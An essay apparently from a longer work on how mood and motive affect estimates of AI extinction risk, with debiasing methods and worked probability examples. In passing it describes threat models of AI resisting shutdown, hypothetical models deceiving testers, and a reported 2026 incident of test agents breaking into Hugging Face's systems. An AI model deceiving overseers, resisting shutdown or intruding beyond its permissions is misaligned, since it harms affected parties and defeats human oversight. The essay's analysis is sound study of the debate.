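A third possibility is that Cowen's reasons persuaded him on their merits. He set them out in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023). He argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He distrusted long arguments about doom because he thought it was easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how it holds together, so people who keep talking about the future talk themselves into pessimism. He also argued that the old stability was ending anyway, that waiting might let China take the lead, and that AI could help with other dangers.

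The argument from uncertainty is weak. As Scott Alexander pointed out in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, when people have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. Unlikely scenarios can also add up. A hundred independent paths to catastrophe, each with a 0.2 percent chance, would together create about an 18 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If nobody can predict the outcome, an estimate of 0.01 percent is as hard to justify as one of 95 percent.

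Cowen also applied his agnosticism unevenly. He wrote that no one can predict the results of such technologies, but also that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. He could defend the second claim by saying that fire and the printing press turned out well on balance, but then he would be using history to predict the future, and worried people may do the same. He also described nearly all responses to AI, from optimists and pessimists alike, as "copes", but said his own way of framing the question helped him come to terms with it, so the label may apply to his view too.

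The public record fits neither explanation well. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes a talk from December 2022 in which Cowen already sounded sceptical. The open letters of 2023 came months later, so he did not invent his scepticism to answer them. He has funded some alignment research, but he mentioned this openly and said that people should work on alignment as they work on improving every technology, so the funding doesn't necessarily mean that he privately accepts the danger.

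Cowen's column on the 2023 extinction statement fits the advocacy theory better. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, he said in passing that he did not think AI was on course to pose an extinction risk, without arguing for it. Nearly all his objections were political. He predicted that the word "extinction" would give control of the issue to national security officials, who would want to speed AI up. He also noted that few of the signers came from the Midwest or the South, and that they had recommended no policies. One would expect such objections from someone who judges statements by their effects. Yet someone who wanted the worried side to fail would be unlikely to point out that it needed a broader range of supporters, such as car dealers. Another reader suggested that Cowen was trying to make worried people argue better in public. Mowshowitz thought this explanation was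 too clever, since the advice was of little use.

*AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) predicted both an age of flourishing and a crisis over what it means to be a person. A strict believer in the dial would have left out the crisis. The reader who thought Cowen was coaching his opponents had also noticed that he writes with nuance about immigration, and Mowshowitz replied that the dial theory allows some nuance. But if the theory is compatible with both blunt and nuanced articles, neither kind can be evidence against it.

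Andreessen's case is different. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". He clearly wanted to influence politicians, but most campaigners believe what they campaign for. For both men, the decisive evidence would be a private estimate of the risk well above the public one. Mowshowitz did not produce any, so sincere belief, perhaps with some ordinary bias, is the simpler explanation.

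### Other explanations of the disagreement

People may disagree about AI because they start from different premises or know different things. Two studies examined these possible reasons for disagreement about existential risk, though neither involved asking anyone for a probability.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's views into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition.

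On existential risk, this gave 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible. They then searched each incompatible pair for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
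|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Speakers mentioned current facts most often, but disagreed about them much less than they would have if every kind of premise were equally contentious. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They differed mainly over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure.

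Koçak and colleagues identify where the two sides disagree, but make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do. LeCun may expect gradual progress because of what he knows about building AI systems, or because he is an optimist. Mood can also influence forecasts and causal claims most easily, since nobody can look up the answer. If motivated reasoners need a justification that seems reasonable, as Kunda argued, they too would accept the established facts and differ about the future. So the result is evidence against the idea that the two sides want different things, but only very weak evidence against mood affiliation.

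The same data, which the researchers have published, might allow a better test. Guests who spoke about both extinction and jobs could be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other. If their answers on the two questions matched much more closely than their stated premises could explain, a general outlook would be a likely cause.

The method has other weaknesses. Guests on one technology podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and they may not say what they privately think. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they were judging whether the models had understood each speaker, not whether the models had correctly found the point where two speakers disagreed. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions,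 so they contain far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would. The margins of error account for this.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and their agreement with nine statements about AI. One of the four ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

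The survey respondents' beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may be unable to control. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.40 to −0.05.

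Of the experts in Field's survey, 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others had heard of it or knew a little. Field's abstract is therefore wrong that only 21 percent had heard of it.

Learning about AI safety may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Someone who thinks the danger is absurd won't study instrumental convergence. Field also found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from ignorance.

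He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Two were about the dangers of AI, one warned mainly about other technologies, and one was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants' opinions barely changed, and he could not show that any text had an effect. This result doesn't support his theory, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because a few pages can't remedy years of unfamiliarity. The sample was also small and self-selected. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and about nine percent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study.

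### A five-step test

A reader can examine an accusation of mood affiliation in five steps. The example here is Andreessen's claim that AI risk is a cult.

1. Restate the argument without the motive. Leave out the cult, and Yudkowsky's argument is roughly that developers can't yet give an AI system the goals they intend, that a system with other goals would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and that a capable enough system would succeed. A reader can examine each claim without knowing who made it. If nothing had remained except a sense that things are going badly, the accusation would matter more, because there would be no argument to assess.

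2. Name the views that ought to be independent. Andreessen's accusation fails here, because he mentions only beliefs that follow from one another, such as that AI will transform the world and that governments should therefore restrict it. His own essay is easier to accuse. He tells readers that AI won't kill them because it isn't alive, and that it won't cause mass unemployment because cheaper goods create demand for new work. Neither reason supports the other conclusion, so optimism may be what connects them. In his defence, he also has a general theory that new technologies regularly cause panics and then turn out well, which could honestly lead him to expect both.

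3. Reverse the accusation and see whether it fits equally well. Andreessen says that worried people expect a total transformation of society, as members of apocalyptic cults do. But he also calls AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created, and its development a moral obligation. Religion News Service describes critics who apply religious language to both camps, saying that some techno-optimists "deify AI" and that stories of extinction make it seem godlike. The charge about money can be reversed too, since investors also earn their living from a view of AI. If an accusation fits both sides equally, it can't favour either. If it fits one side better, perhaps because that side has far more money at stake, the difference counts for something.

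4. Find a prediction that only the mood explanation makes. That worried people make friends with one another is no help, because they would do so whether or not they were right. A better method is to ask people, before a safety test, what each possible result would do to their estimates. Suppose a woman puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 20 percent and says she would move to 25 percent if the model deceived its testers. If she thinks deception and honesty equally likely, then honesty should take her down to 15 percent. If she instead finds an honest result just as alarming, because the model must be hiding something, dread is probably guiding her. The same test would expose a hopeful man who finds both results reassuring.

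5. Answer the argument anyway. Andreessen himself writes that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives. His own claim that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive deserves a reply that ignores his investments. A chess program isn't alive and has no evolved instincts, but it protects its queen because losing her would make it less likely to win. This doesn't show that future systems will have dangerous goals, only that being lifeless won't prevent it. Likewise, *unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on parables and makes no testable predictions. The complaint needs an answer even if the person making it has never liked either of them.

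Motives matter more when someone asks readers to take his word for something. If Andreessen said that he had seen confidential safety tests and that they were reassuring, readers couldn't check the tests and would have to consider what he stood to gain. The same would be true of a safety researcher who said that confidential tests were terrifying.

### When a feeling counts as evidence

A worried person might admit to the mood but deny that it is a mistake. If there is a 30 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, dread makes more sense than cheerfulness. Bryan Caplan turns this idea into a test, the "missing mood", which compares how a view's supporters feel with how a reasonable person who held it would feel. A reasonable supporter of a war, for instance, would be sorry for the innocent people it will kill. If the supporters are mostly exhilarated, they probably haven't thought hard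 about those deaths.

Both sides of the AI debate can fail this test. Someone who expects a catastrophe should be delighted by a promising idea for preventing it, even one from a company she dislikes. Someone who accepts a 2 percent chance of extinction to get cheaper medicine and faster growth should sound at least a little regretful about the risk.

People make a similar argument from what someone hasn't done. Cowen's column raises the obvious objection that the AI developers who signed the extinction warning should stop building the technology if they are so concerned. Andreessen thinks they exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important. But Cowen also offers what he calls "a perfectly legitimate response", that if they stopped, someone less responsible would take their place. So their decision to keep building the technology reveals less about how concerned they are than it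 seems to.

A missing mood is usually weak evidence. Suppose 60 percent of people who have thought carefully about accepting a 2 percent risk express regret, compared with 30 percent of people who haven't. If a columnist expresses none, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 0.57, so a reader who saw a 50 percent chance that she had thought carefully should lower it to about 36 percent. Even that reduction may be too large, because writers choose their tone to suit an audience, and some people joke about what frightens them most. Her lack of regret also isn't direct evidence about whether the risk is really 2 percent.

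A feeling is evidence about AI itself only if it occurs more often when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose an engineer has worked on a hundred software releases, ten of which had serious faults. She felt uneasy before eight of the ten faulty releases and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 26 releases that made her uneasy, 31 percent were faulty, compared with 10 percent of all releases. Her colleagues should take her unease seriously, because she has probably noticed something she can't put into words.

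Nobody has a record like hers for human extinction. Someone's fear of it may still reflect real experience, such as years of watching AI systems behave in ways their makers didn't intend, but no one can check how often such fear is right. A feeling can also lead a person to count the same evidence twice. If a convincing argument frightened him, his fear doesn't make the argument any stronger. Likewise, an investor who feels calm because ten earlier technological scares came to nothing shouldn't treat the calm as further evidence, and should ask how closely those technologies resembled AI.

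## Correcting one's own estimate

A person who wonders whether a mood has influenced her own P(doom) can do something that no critic can do for her. She can write down what she feels and expects before she sees the evidence, and then follow a procedure with five steps:

1. Before reading, record the estimate and the feeling.
2. Answer the questions inside "AI risk" separately.
3. Write down what each possible result would do to the estimate.
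4. After reading, argue the opposite case.
5. Return to the estimate on another day.

Psychologists have tested some of the techniques involved, but on topics such as social issues, impressions of personality and business decisions. No one in those trials estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Why looking inward is not enough

She needs a written record because people are bad at finding bias by examining their own thoughts, though they see it much more readily in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. The next year's class also rated themselves as less biased than their own classmates, by 5.05 to 5.85, which can't be explained by Stanford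 students reasoning better than most Americans. They did not claim to be any better than their classmates about procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people notice in themselves as they happen.

In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people do this, and predicted how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 24 percent of the 79 expected less favorable ratings than they had given themselves, while 63 percent said their ratings had been accurate and 13 percent said they had been too modest. Some of the 79 were presumably right, but nearly everyone in the study had claimed to be better than average.

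Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated parts of this research with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*. They found a similar gap between how biased participants thought they were and how biased they thought others were. Unlike Pronin's students, these participants also claimed to have fewer shortcomings, such as procrastination, than others, but that gap was smaller than the one for bias.

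One explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour and themselves by their thoughts. A man who is hopeful about AI searches his thoughts for a mood and finds only arguments that seem sound to him, but he notices that a worried colleague shares every alarming article. If both read about mood affiliation, each will probably think it describes the other.

### Recording the estimate and separating the questions

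A record of a P(doom) should state the event, the date and any conditions, and describe the forecaster's feeling and its likely cause. An entry might read: "Human extinction caused by AI before 2100, whatever governments do: 8 percent. Anxious, mostly about my father's operation." The operation has nothing to do with AI, so the forecaster might put off her reading until next week. If a news story about AI had made her anxious, she could note which one so that she doesn't count it again when she comes across it in the evidence.

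Someone who keeps no record of her past estimates may remember them as closer to her present view than they were. If she has moved from 5 to 15 percent, she can sincerely believe that she was always at about 12.

Next, she separately answers the bundled questions about the pace of progress, the chance of catastrophe, the benefits, the prospects of safety research and the best policy, giving a reason for each answer. If her reason is always that technology companies can't be trusted, it is worth checking whether that distrust supports each answer. It is a fair reason to expect careless deployment, but it gives her little basis for expecting that AI will not help doctors.

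For the policy question she can use a test from moral philosophy. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to detect status quo bias, a preference for the present state of things merely because it is the present state. Its main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence. If someone thinks raising it would be bad, one asks whether lowering it would be good. If he says that would be bad too, he has to explain why the current level is the best one. The LessWrong page *Reversal test* applies the same question to the length of human life and quotes Bostrom and Ord's reasoning that a quantity can take many values and very few can be optimal, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

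A hopeful reader who opposes slowing AI development by a third can ask himself whether he would like it to go a third faster. A worried reader who opposes weakening a safety rule can ask herself whether she would like it to be stricter. Either may have a good reason to answer no. For instance, engineers may have built their testing around the existing rule, so a change in either direction would waste a year of work. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give such a reason.

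The test is a philosophical argument that detects attachment to the present rather than a general leaning. Someone who would want AI development to slow down whatever its current speed passes easily, as does someone who would always want it to speed up, even if mood alone determines what they want. The test also can't check a probability, because a probability isn't something people choose to raise or lower for its effects.

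### What would change the estimate

The third step relies on a rule about probabilities: today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, with each weighted by how likely it is. If a person will learn whether some event has happened, and gives it a chance $q$, then

$$P_{\text{today}} = q \times P_{\text{if it happens}} + (1-q) \times P_{\text{if it does not}}.$$

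Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent. She thinks there is an even chance that a new model will deceive its testers, and says deception would raise her estimate to 16 percent. Honest behavior must then lower it to 4 percent, because her current estimate should equal the average of the two possible later ones. If she says honest behavior would leave her at 10, the average is 13. Then either her estimate should already be 13, or 16 is too high, or honest behavior should lower her estimate below 10.

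The possible rise and fall in her estimate need not be equal. If her estimate is 10 percent, and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a finding of deception that would raise it only to 11, a finding of honesty should lower it to 6. She can therefore think she will probably become slightly more worried, as long as she also accepts a smaller chance that her worry will fall by more.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applied the rule to AI and described a pattern that Carlsmith had seen in himself and others. A company releases a better model, people try it, and many who were not worried become much more worried. This is reasonable if the model surprised them. But if they had expected a model about that good, they already had most of the information and should have been worried before.

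He gave an example about GPT-6, which was then years away. A person is 80 percent sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, he will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. His estimate today should be

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%.$$

A person asked for their P(doom) may consult their feelings, find that a distant model doesn't frighten them, and say 10 percent.

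Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8 percent, so he was predicting that if he saw such a system, he would feel about 92 percent sure that humanity would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

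The rule also limits how far a person can expect to move. If her estimate is 1 percent, the chance that it will ever reach 10 percent can't be more than one in ten, because a larger chance would bring the average above 1 percent. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever grow by a factor of $x$ is at most $1/x$. Carlsmith applied this to David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99 percent sure of never seeing evidence that would justify 0.2 percent. (Thorstad later called the number too generous, and was not convinced that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.) The same limit applies to despair. A person who is 99.99 percent sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping to 99 percent.

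A person can still predict which way her estimate will move. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell them so. They therefore have an 80 percent chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero. Weighted by probability, these average to 8 percent, which is their current estimate. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe may be in the same position, and can reasonably expect to grow more worried for some years, though this doesn't justify a jump to 50 percent.

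The weak point in Carlsmith's argument is the step from an inconsistency to a higher estimate. A man who is afraid of flying can predict that he will think a crash much more likely once on board. He shouldn't raise his estimate at home, because he knows the later one will be wrong. Carlsmith raises this example himself and considers it a judgement call. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and says the same should hold if that self turns out to be less afraid. A sceptic could reply that seeing a clever machine tends to frighten people without informing them. The rule can't settle this, because it shows only that the calm and frightened estimates are inconsistent.

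A person can sometimes settle it by asking what she would know later that she doesn't know now. If she would learn a fact, such as that the new model can plan for weeks without help, she can say today what that would imply. If she would learn only what it is like to talk to the model, her reaction deserves less weight.

A forecaster should not ignore evidence to stay consistent with her past estimates. Carlsmith warns that someone who said 0.1 percent last year, and now finds good reasons for 10 percent, should admit the mistake and change the estimate. An earlier estimate is a reason to resist a large change only if it was well considered, and hers may have been a guess.

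### Arguing the opposite case

Someone correcting her own estimate reads the new evidence and then argues against her own reading of it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite easier to notice. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

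People who misread evidence may already believe they are being fair, as Pronin's students did, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do. A better instruction is to imagine that the same study had produced the opposite result, and to ask whether one would have judged its methods the same way. A hopeful reader who has accepted a test in which a model behaved honestly can imagine that the model had lied. If he would then have complained that the testers tried only 20 scenarios, he should make the same complaint now. A worried reader can do the same with a test in which the model lied.

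The technique also helps against anchors, numbers that people see before making an estimate and that pull the estimate towards them. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts to list arguments against an anchor, and found that this reduced its effect. A reader who has just heard a famous scientist say "50 percent" could therefore list reasons why 50 is too high or too low before giving her own number. This may not remove the effect entirely, so she would do better to write down her own number before hearing the scientist's.

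Considering the opposite can fail if the person comes up with only a weak opposing argument. A worried reader might write that AI is safe because companies want to make money, refute this in a sentence, and become more certain. She also has to stop looking for counterarguments at some point. Nearly every claim about AI has one, and the fact that a counterargument exists is little evidence that it is strong.

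Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" is meant to show whether an opponent is feeble. Caplan (2011) adapted the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human, by proposing that people try to pass for their political opponents. He was responding to the economist Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could imitate conservatives but not the reverse. *Against ideological Turing test* (2014), a critical blog post, quotes the procedure. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, his own copy of the post, Caplan offered to bet that any libertarian with a doctorate from a leading programme would fool more voters than Krugman.

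A worried reader could write a one-page case for a 1 percent risk, mix it with three pages by people who hold that view, and ask others who hold it to pick out hers. A hopeful reader could do the same with a case for 50 percent. If the judges spot the page at once, they can tell the writer which argument gave it away, and she learns what she had misunderstood.

Soon after Caplan's post, a libertarian blogger tried to imitate liberal arguments, and most of those who responded found the imitation unconvincing. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he pointed out that it wasn't a proper test because his readers had known who he was. He also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric. If he was right, the test partly measures tone, and someone could pass by copying opponents' insults or fail despite understanding their best argument. Someone could also pass without giving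 that argument any weight, for example by arguing convincingly that AI risk is high while still estimating it at 1 percent. Caplan offered the test as a measure of understanding, and neither his proposal nor the blogger's attempt shows that taking it improves anyone's estimates.

### Returning on another day

Carlsmith reports that his concern varies a good deal. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the story of AI systems rising up together strikes him as suspiciously specific. One of his readers calculated how strange such swings would be in a perfect reasoner. An estimate of 20 percent can have at most a two-in-three chance of rising to 30, and one of 30 at most a seven-in-eight chance of falling back to 20. Ten complete swings in a row therefore have a probability of

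$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.005,$$

or about half a percent. Someone who moves back and forth every few days is almost certainly reacting to something other than evidence.

A person's estimate may change from day to day because of memory as well as mood. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, each day's estimate leaves out some of the evidence, and an average over several days should be better than any single estimate.

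A reader can make a fresh estimate of the risk on, say, five days over two weeks, without looking at the earlier ones, and note the strongest consideration each time. If she gets 4, 12, 6, 15 and 8 percent, the average is 9. Her notes may show that she thought about progress in safety research on the low days and competition between companies on the high days, in which case she can now consider both together. If the notes are the same every day and only her mood differs, the swings are not evidence about AI.

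Waiting and then estimating again removes the effect of passing moods, but not of a settled outlook. A lifelong pessimist who estimates the risk five times, on different days, may get 40, 42, 39, 41 and 40 percent and mistake this consistency for objectivity.

### Training

The preceding techniques ask people to correct themselves as they go, but people can also be trained beforehand. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared a half-hour training video with a computer game of about an hour. In the first of two experiments, the training covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when the situation explains it better. The video defined each bias, gave examples and suggested remedies. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. After each level,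 they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

Of the 243 people who completed the laboratory session, 160 played the game and 83 watched the video. Players' bias scores fell by 46 percent straight afterwards and were still 35 percent lower two months later. Viewers' scores fell by 19 percent and were 20 percent lower after two months. The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not covered. In a second experiment, on three other biases, players' scores were 32 percent lower straight after the game and 24 percent lower three months later.

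Immediately after training, the video's viewers averaged 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising and telling apart the biases, compared with 59 for the players. The viewers nevertheless remained more biased than the players. A reader who can define mood affiliation may therefore be no better at avoiding it, and may need practice with feedback.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Repeated testing can't explain why the game did better than the video, since the researchers assigned people at random, but the game's length might, since it lasted twice as long. About a fifth of the people who finished the first laboratory session did not complete the follow-up.

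Sellier and colleagues tested a game meant to reduce cognitive bias on students who did not know their bias was being measured. According to the abstract of *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019), 290 graduate students played it either before or after solving a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Those who trained first were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that confirmed their initial hypothesis. The course timetable determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

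PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* treats the result as evidence that training doesn't make people overcorrect, because the trained students chose the best solution more often. But the confirming solution was wrong in this case, so a student who had merely learned to distrust her first idea would also have done well. To detect overcorrection, researchers would need to test whether trained students also abandon their first idea in a case where it is right.

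The game could give players immediate feedback because its designers knew which answers were biased. A reader can't get that feedback on her P(doom), so she may learn to look for evidence against her view but not find out whether she has looked hard enough.

### One event and two readers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose two readers agree that such a break-in was twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2100 as if it isn't. This is a likelihood ratio of 2, so each reader's odds of catastrophe double. The first reader started at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and moves to 2 to 19, which is 9.5 percent. The second started at 50 percent, or even odds, and moves to 2 to 1, which is 67 percent. They gave the event the same weight, even though the first reader's estimate rose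 by less than five points and the second's by 17.

They might also defend different ratios. The following reasons and numbers are invented. The middle columns give the chance of such a break-in by the end of 2026 in each case.

| Start | Reason | If catastrophe is coming | If it is not | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | New industries have accidents while they learn | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 6.2% |
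| 5% | An early scare makes companies careful | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 4.0% |
| 50% | Developers in control of their agents would rarely let this happen | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | Break-ins were nearly certain either way | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

The readers could have written any of these reasons in June, and each one commits the reader who gives it to other conclusions. If an early scare is good news, a year without one is bad news and, by the rule for expected updates, should have raised the hopeful reader's estimate from 5 to 5.9 percent. If the break-in raises the worried reader's estimate from 50 to 80 percent, a year without one should have lowered it to 32. He can ask himself whether it really would have. The last row is awkward for anyone who has predicted such incidents for years and now calls this one a turning point, because if he expected them in safe worlds too, he has learned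 very little from it.

Other reasons are much easier to find afterwards. The hopeful reader may say that the break-in doesn't count because it happened during a test. If she had made that rule in June, she would also have had to ignore every test in which agents stayed where they belonged. The worried reader may say that if this incident became public, the companies must be hiding worse ones. If there had been no news, he might have found the silence ominous, as Earl Warren did, and raised his estimate anyway.

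A reason can be good even if nobody wrote it down beforehand, because an investigation can turn up details about the agents' behavior that no one would have thought to list. The reader can test such a detail by imagining that it had pointed the other way and asking whether she would have given it as much weight. If she has no record from before July, her old messages may show what she expected. If they don't, she can write down her ratios for the next such event, including what she will conclude if a year passes without one.

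### Correcting too far

Suppose a hopeful reader who puts the risk at 3 percent discovers that she has been checking alarming papers for errors but not reassuring ones. Her estimate is probably too low, but she doesn't know by how much, so jumping to 30 percent would be arbitrary. She would do better to check the reassuring papers as strictly as she checked the others. Her estimate should rise if most of them have serious faults, but it may hardly change if they hold up, even though her method was bad. A worried reader at 60 percent who has been too hard on reassuring papers should likewise recheck them before lowering his estimate.

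It is especially tempting to move towards the middle in order to seem balanced. But 50 percent is not a neutral answer to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It is a claim that extinction is as likely as not, and it needs as much support as 2 percent or 95 percent. The middle isn't even well defined. Taking LeCun's estimate as 0.01 percent and Yudkowsky's as 95 percent, the ordinary average is about 47.5 percent. If one averages the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root, the result is

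$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{9999} \times \frac{19}{1}} \approx 0.044,$$

or a probability of about 4 percent. Someone who wants to look moderate could choose either.

The opinions of other well-informed people are evidence, and a reader who finds that many of them disagree with her may have good reason to move toward their view. How far she should move depends on what they know, whether they reached their views independently, and whether she had already taken those views into account. Someone who raises her estimate from 2 to 20 percent because her friends consider 2 percent naive is choosing a number to win approval, as is someone who lowers hers from 90 to 50 percent to avoid sounding like a fanatic.

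## Structured disagreement between people with opposite views

A reader who is worried about AI may produce only a weak case for low risk if she argues it alone. Someone who believes the risk is low can give her the strong version, and will notice where she hasn't questioned her own evidence enough. She can do the same for him. A structured disagreement gives two such people rules that keep them discussing the question rather than each other's motives. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two such exercises that covered AI. In the second, participants spent two months on the problem and learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but at the end the worried group's median estimate of the risk was still more than 150 times the sceptical group's.

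### How to run one

The two people first agree on the event and the date. In the second exercise, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Under this definition, a disaster that killed seven billion people wouldn't count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

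Each person then writes down an estimate privately, so that neither anchors on the other's number. Next they exchange reasons, and each summarises the other's case until the other accepts the summary. This serves the same purpose as Caplan's ideological Turing test, with the opponent as judge.

After that they look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the main dispute. A useful crux will have an answer within a few years. For each crux, both people state how likely a "yes" is and how likely they would consider the catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". Each person's numbers must satisfy the rule for expected updates.

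They also have to agree on what "after a yes" means. Suppose the crux is whether the United States will pass a strict AI law by 2030. The law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had turned out frightening enough to make politicians act. Someone who says "my estimate would rise" may be thinking of the second effect while her partner thinks of the first. It is usually better to include everything the answer would reveal about the world, as most of Rosenberg's participants seem to have done.

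Finally, both make new private estimates and write down which fact or argument moved them.

### A crux worked through

Suppose a worried person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent. Their crux is whether, by the end of 2030, independent testers will find that an AI system can copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. They write down these numbers:

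| | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Catastrophe today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Gap in points | | 24.5 | 9.5 | 19 |

Both are consistent. Her estimate is $0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 10 = 20$, and his is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$.

A "yes" would make both of them more worried, but it would move her ten points and him only four and a half, so the gap would grow from 19 points to 24.5. A "no" would halve the gap. They would therefore move closer mainly because she became less worried, and nothing in the table shows them reaching a compromise.

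Whether they should expect the gap to shrink depends on how likely a "yes" is, and they disagree about that too. By her probabilities, the average gap afterwards is $0.5 \times 24.5 + 0.5 \times 9.5 = 17$ points. By his, it is $0.1 \times 24.5 + 0.9 \times 9.5 = 11$ points. Each expects the change to come from the other's estimate. On average, she expects the evidence to raise his to 3 percent, and he expects it to lower hers to 12 percent.

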